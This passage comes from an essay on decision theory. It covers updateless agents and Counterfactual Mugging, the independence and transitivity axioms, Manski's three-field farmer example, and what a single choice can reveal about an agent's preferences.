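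An agent with acyclic preferences has a maximal plan on any finite menu, even if it violates independence. If it also prefers each result without a wasted fee, that plan never includes one. Mr. S., by contrast, can avoid a wasted fee only by adding another rule. That rule still leaves him with A, B and C, and whichever he picks, he prefers another of the three.

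## An agent that never faces a second menu

In the last few sections, the agents that avoided paying for nothing all made a plan and kept to it. An *updateless agent* can avoid paying for nothing without having made a plan. It acts on the policy that looks best from its initial standpoint, and it keeps possibilities in its calculations after learning that they didn't happen.

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega is an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what anyone would do. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for £100 (the original is in dollars). If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent £10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement when Omega announces that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. Omega will never come back,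 so paying brings no later reward.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +£10,000 | −£100 | £4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Before the toss, an agent that maximises expected money would choose to pay. After tails, an agent that considers only what is still possible compares losing £100 with losing nothing, and refuses. The updateless agent pays because it still compares the two rows of the table. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, updateless decision theory recommends paying because the decision influences what happens both if the coin lands heads and if it lands tails, while causal decision theory, which counts only what the decision causes, recommends refusing.

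A resolute chooser carries out a plan it has already made, but here the agent never had the chance to make one. Nesov points out that an agent that had known about the deal could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused to pay. The updateless agent instead works out which policy it would have chosen and follows it.

One commenter under Nesov's post argued that you should want to be the sort of person who pays, which means paying when the time comes. Another replied that the coin has already landed, so the chances are no longer even. The two agree about the facts but disagree about Hammond's second premise, that an agent should consider only what is still possible.

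A third commenter offered a more ordinary case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You aren't home, so your neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. One reader thought you would owe him the $100, but others noted that you will go on living next to him, which gives you a reason to pay that you don't have with Omega.

An agent can pay Omega and still satisfy independence. Paying may look like a violation because after tails the agent would rather keep £100 than lose it, yet before the toss it prefers the policy that loses it. But independence applies only to mixtures that share their other component, and these two policies also differ after heads, where the paying policy gives £10,000 and the other gives nothing.

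### How the agent ranks lotteries and when it chooses

Discussions of updateless agents often run together two questions: how the agent ranks lotteries, and from what standpoint it chooses its policy. Some of the ranking rules from earlier sections show that the answers can vary separately:

| Ranking rule | Chooses before the toss | Chooses after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money | Pays | Refuses |
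| Lower of two draws | Pays | Refuses |
| Median | Refuses | Refuses |

The agent that values a lottery at the average of the lower of two draws values the policy of paying at ¼ × £10,000 − ¾ × £100 = £2,425. The median maximiser refuses however large the prize is, because the median of the same policy is −£100. If Omega offered only £250, the expected-money agent would still pay, because the policy would be worth £75 on average. The agent that uses the lower of two draws would refuse, because it needs a prize above £300.

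The table of policies assigns a lottery to each policy on the assumption that Omega's prediction changes with the agent's policy. If the agent treated the prediction as already fixed, paying would cost it £50 on average whatever Omega had predicted, so it would refuse even before the toss.

In an ordinary decision tree, where nobody predicts the agent's choices, an expected utility maximiser does the same thing whether it settles on a policy in advance or chooses as it goes. In the first section, the agent could keep £40 or stake it on a gamble, and its best policy before the coin toss was to stake after heads and keep after tails. If it waits for the coin, the gamble is worth £50 after heads and £20 after tails, so it makes the same choices. The timing matters to an expected utility maximiser only when someone like Omega predicts its choices, but it can matter to an agent with the Allais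 preferences even in an ordinary tree.

An updateless agent can start with any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, with or without ties. It works out the lottery that each policy produces and follows a policy whose lottery ranks highest. Updateless decision theory usually has the agent maximise expected utility, but this procedure works just as well with a ranking that violates independence.

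Some defenders of updateless choice go further and say that the case for independence was mistaken from the beginning. In their view, every argument for independence assumes that an agent stops caring about a possibility once an observation has ruled it out. Anyone who accepts that assumption should refuse to pay Omega, so someone who pays has already rejected it and needs some other reason to accept independence. These defenders claim that a rational agent may maximise expected utility but doesn't have to.

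This is a good reply to Hammond's argument and to Gustafsson's money pumps, which rely on that assumption. It works less well against Samuelson, whose argument that tea on heads can't improve milk on tails concerns a single lottery and involves no observation. So "every argument" is too strong, though the arguments this reply answers are the ones in which an agent can incur losses.

### Nothing to be coherent with

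The position so far gives up independence but keeps a transitive ranking. One writer on updateless choice goes further, arguing that a decision can be coherent or incoherent only with other decisions. On this view, an agent that picks a policy once and for all makes a single decision, which has no others to be coherent with.

We can still ask what the agent would have chosen from a different menu, but only by imagining that someone forbids most of the policies after its preferences are settled and just before it decides, and that it then takes the change into account. Nothing like this happens to the agent. If the reason for maximising expected utility was to make choices from different menus consistent, an agent with only one menu doesn't have that reason.

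If this argument works against independence, it seems to work against transitivity too. Suppose an agent would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. These are choices from three menus of two options each. An agent that makes only one choice, from a menu of all three options, never faces any of those menus. If it takes A, it makes no other choice that conflicts with that one.

The agent still has to decide, usually by comparing the options with one another. These comparisons all take place within the one decision, so they don't require imagining a different menu. If they form a cycle at the top of the menu, the agent has no maximal option. Violating independence doesn't cause this problem.

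The argument therefore removes transitivity as a rule about choices from different menus. An agent that chooses by comparing options must still meet the weaker requirement that its actual menu contain at least one option to which it prefers no other. Even this doesn't apply to an agent that chooses in some other way, such as by taking the first listed policy that guarantees at least £40.

The writer who made the argument doesn't think it settles the matter, and believes that any decision theory needs some principle of coherence, though it isn't clear which. For someone who wants money, handing £100 to Omega makes sense only as part of a policy, and the single decision to adopt that policy connects all the agent's acts. An agent that decides repeatedly makes no such decision, so something else has to connect its acts if they are to count as the acts of one agent with one set of aims. On this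 view, expected utility theory wrongly ignores possibilities that didn't happen, updateless choice lacks an account of coherence, and neither can be used to refute the other while both are incomplete.

This reservation seems fair, because the argument can't show that any agent has only one menu. It shows that an agent with one menu doesn't need to be coherent across menus.

### The farmer's three fields

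Manski's *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008) reached a similar view without considering updateless agents. Manski starts from the premise that advice to an agent should "promote welfare maximization in the choice problem the decision maker actually faces". Axioms that link choices from different menus don't do this, so he gives them no authority.

The only two rules left are that the agent shouldn't choose an option that another dominates state-wise and, if it uses probabilities, shouldn't choose a stochastically dominated one either. Maximising expected utility is one acceptable way to choose among the remaining options, but Manski says that the agent might just as well maximise a quantile such as the median. Removing dominated options before applying the median rule breaks the tie between death and a light injury, as his 1988 repair of that rule did, but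 the agent would still refuse fire insurance.

Manski had not expected transitivity to cause difficulty, but he found it hard to justify on these terms. He imagines a farmer with three fields. The farmer can plant corn or soy in the first, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. In a good year for corn, a field of corn makes a profit of 2 and a field of soy loses 1. In a good year for soy, soy makes 2 and corn loses 1. An empty field makes 0. The farmer doesn't know which kind of year is coming or how likely each is.

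| First field | Second field | Third field | Profit in a corn year | Profit in a soy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Soy | Corn | 3 | 0 |
| Corn | Soy | Empty | 1 | 1 |
| Corn | Empty | Corn | 4 | −2 |
| Corn | Empty | Empty | 2 | −1 |
| Soy | Soy | Corn | 0 | 3 |
| Soy | Soy | Empty | −2 | 4 |
| Soy | Empty | Corn | 1 | 1 |
| Soy | Empty | Empty | −1 | 2 |

Two of the eight plans are dominated. The fourth does worse than the first in both kinds of year, and the eighth does worse than the fifth. The farmer may choose any of the other six. If he wants to maximize his worst-case profit, he will choose the second or the seventh, which guarantee a profit of 1. In the second plan he takes corn over soy, soy over an empty field, and an empty field over corn, which looks like a preference cycle.

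But the farmer is spreading his risk over three fields, and his ranking of the eight plans by their worst profit contains no cycle. A cycle appears only if we treat each field as a separate decision. So the example shows that one sensible choice can contain parts that look cyclic, but not that an agent can manage with a cycle among the options on its menu.

In another version, the farmer will be able to plant only one of the three fields. He doesn't know which, and he must commit now to a single policy for what he would plant in each. Manski compares this to programming an industrial robot or an automated trading system, which needs instructions for every case. Now none of the eight policies is dominated, so by his rules the farmer may adopt any of them, including the two that look cyclic.

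Manski finds a clear basis for transitivity only when dominance orders the actions. Suppose corn is never less profitable than soy and sometimes more, and soy is never less profitable than an empty field and sometimes more. Then choosing corn over soy, soy over nothing and corn over nothing dominates every other plan, so the farmer must have these preferences, which are transitive.

None of this justifies the preferences of Mr. S., which form a cycle among posts that he could have for certain. Manski assumes that the agent already has a number for how good each result would be, and a ranking by those numbers can't contain a cycle. Without uncertainty, dominance is just this ranking, so Manski's rules require transitivity. Manski allows apparent cycles only in choices among actions with uncertain results.

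### What one choice can reveal

Suppose an observer sees an agent's only choice and knows what was on the menu. Could the observer tell that the agent's preferences violate transitivity or independence?

If the menu is finite, the choice can't reveal a cycle. Whatever option X the agent took, we can construct a ranking that puts X first and ties all the other options for second. This ranking is transitive, so the agent could have had transitive preferences and made the same choice.

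This remains true if we also know that the agent prefers more money to less, as long as X isn't a poorer version of something else on the menu. We can build the ranking by putting X first, then repeatedly adding a remaining option that isn't a poorer version of another remaining option. The resulting ranking is transitive, with X at the top and every option above its poorer versions.

The agent has done something odd if X is a poorer version of another option. Mr. S. does this if he takes post A minus $20 when he could have had A for free. Given that he prefers more money, he prefers A to A minus $20 whether or not his preferences are cyclic, so A minus $20 isn't maximal. We therefore can't tell from his choice whether his preferences were cyclic or he wasn't paying attention.

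But a single choice can reveal a violation of independence. The parent who pays a penny to toss a coin for a gift is an example. Let S be giving the gift to her son without paying, and D be giving it to her daughter without paying. S− and D− are the same outcomes with the parent a penny poorer. She can choose S, D or the paid toss, which is ½S− + ½D−. Assume that she prefers S to S− and D to D−, and that her preferences are complete and transitive.

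Suppose she finds S at least as good as D. Since she prefers D to D−, she also prefers S to D−. If we mix each half and half with S, independence requires her to prefer S to ½S + ½D−. She also prefers S to S−, so if we mix each half and half with D−, independence requires her to prefer ½S + ½D− to ½S− + ½D−, which is the paid toss. By transitivity, she prefers S to the paid toss. If instead she finds D at least as good as S, the same argument shows that she prefers D to the paid toss. Either way, the paid toss isn't maximal, so if she takes it because she prefers nothing else on the menu to it, she violates independence.

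The observer doesn't need to know which child she favours, if either. But the proof assumes that her preferences are complete. If she can't compare a gift to her son with a gift to her daughter, she may also be unable to compare either gift with the toss, and the toss can then be maximal without violating independence. The proof also assumes that winning a fair toss is the same outcome as being chosen. Otherwise the toss doesn't produce S− or D−, and the proof doesn't apply.

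The penny is also essential. If the toss were free, all three options would be tied for an expected utility maximiser who didn't mind which child got the gift, so they could choose the toss. Many other violations don't show up in a single choice either. For example, taking a sure £1M over a 10/11 chance of £5M conflicts with independence only when the same person also takes a 10% chance of £5M over an 11% chance of £1M. On its own, the first choice might reflect caution, and the second might reflect a desire for the larger prize.

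An observer can misread even a large number of acts if they all come from one policy. Someone watching the farmer plant his three fields might conclude that he has cyclic preferences, and someone who saw an updateless agent hand £100 to Omega might conclude that it doesn't care about money. To interpret these acts correctly, the observer has to know what else the policy covered.

### When the menu changes

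Real agents don't settle everything in one decision, partly because they can't list every situation they might meet. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, that gives £10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying is then worth (1−p) × £4,950 on average, and refusing is worth p × £10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An agent that hadn't thought of No-mega when it chose its policy would have left p out of the calculation.

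Manski's framework has the same gap. If an agent knows it might face a further choice, he can treat this as one more thing the agent is uncertain about. But he doesn't try to describe an agent that expects no further choices and is then surprised by one, because that agent would be in a situation it had thought impossible.

Options can also disappear. Suppose Mr. S. has accepted post D, which he prefers to A, B and C, and the university then abolishes it. The choice among A, B and C, until then hypothetical, is now real. His preferences among them form a cycle, which did no harm while D was available but now leaves him with no maximal option. An agent with acyclic preferences would still have a maximal option among any finite number of remaining options, whether or not it satisfied independence.

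An agent that makes only one choice might still have trouble deciding which standpoint to choose from. Suppose the agent that divides average prizes by five when it might win nothing planned to gamble for £5M if the first draw went well. The draw goes well, but the organisers unexpectedly cut the prize to £4M. If the agent considers only what is left, it values the gamble at about £727,000 and takes the sure £1M. If it judges from the start, when it had an 89% chance of getting nothing, it values gambling at £80,000 and taking the million at £22,000, so it gambles. But at the start it hadn't considered that the prize might change, so it has no earlier judgement to consult. It has to work out what it would have thought, including how likely it would have considered the cut, and there may be no definite answer.

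An agent may also have to leave its later choices to a machine it builds. Suppose the agent that uses the lower of two draws wants a machine to deal with the 100 favourable £1 bets from the section on medians. If the machine copies the agent's rule and considers each bet alone, it will refuse them all. But the agent values taking all 100 at nearly £12, so it would rather build a machine that maximises expected money, which accepts every bet. In this case an agent that violates independence has a good reason to build a successor that satisfies it, although a machine told to accept every bet would do equally well.

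People sometimes argue that agents able to rewrite themselves would end up maximising expected utility, because that would protect them from losses. But an agent that rewrote itself before Omega tossed the coin would also expect to gain £4,950 by becoming the kind of agent that pays. The same incentive would therefore push it towards being updateless, and an updateless agent has less need of independence to avoid losses.

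Mr. S. can't solve his problem by building a successor. If he has to choose among three machines, one that will accept A for him, one that will accept B and one that will accept C, he prefers the C machine to the A machine, the B machine to the C machine, and the A machine to the B machine.
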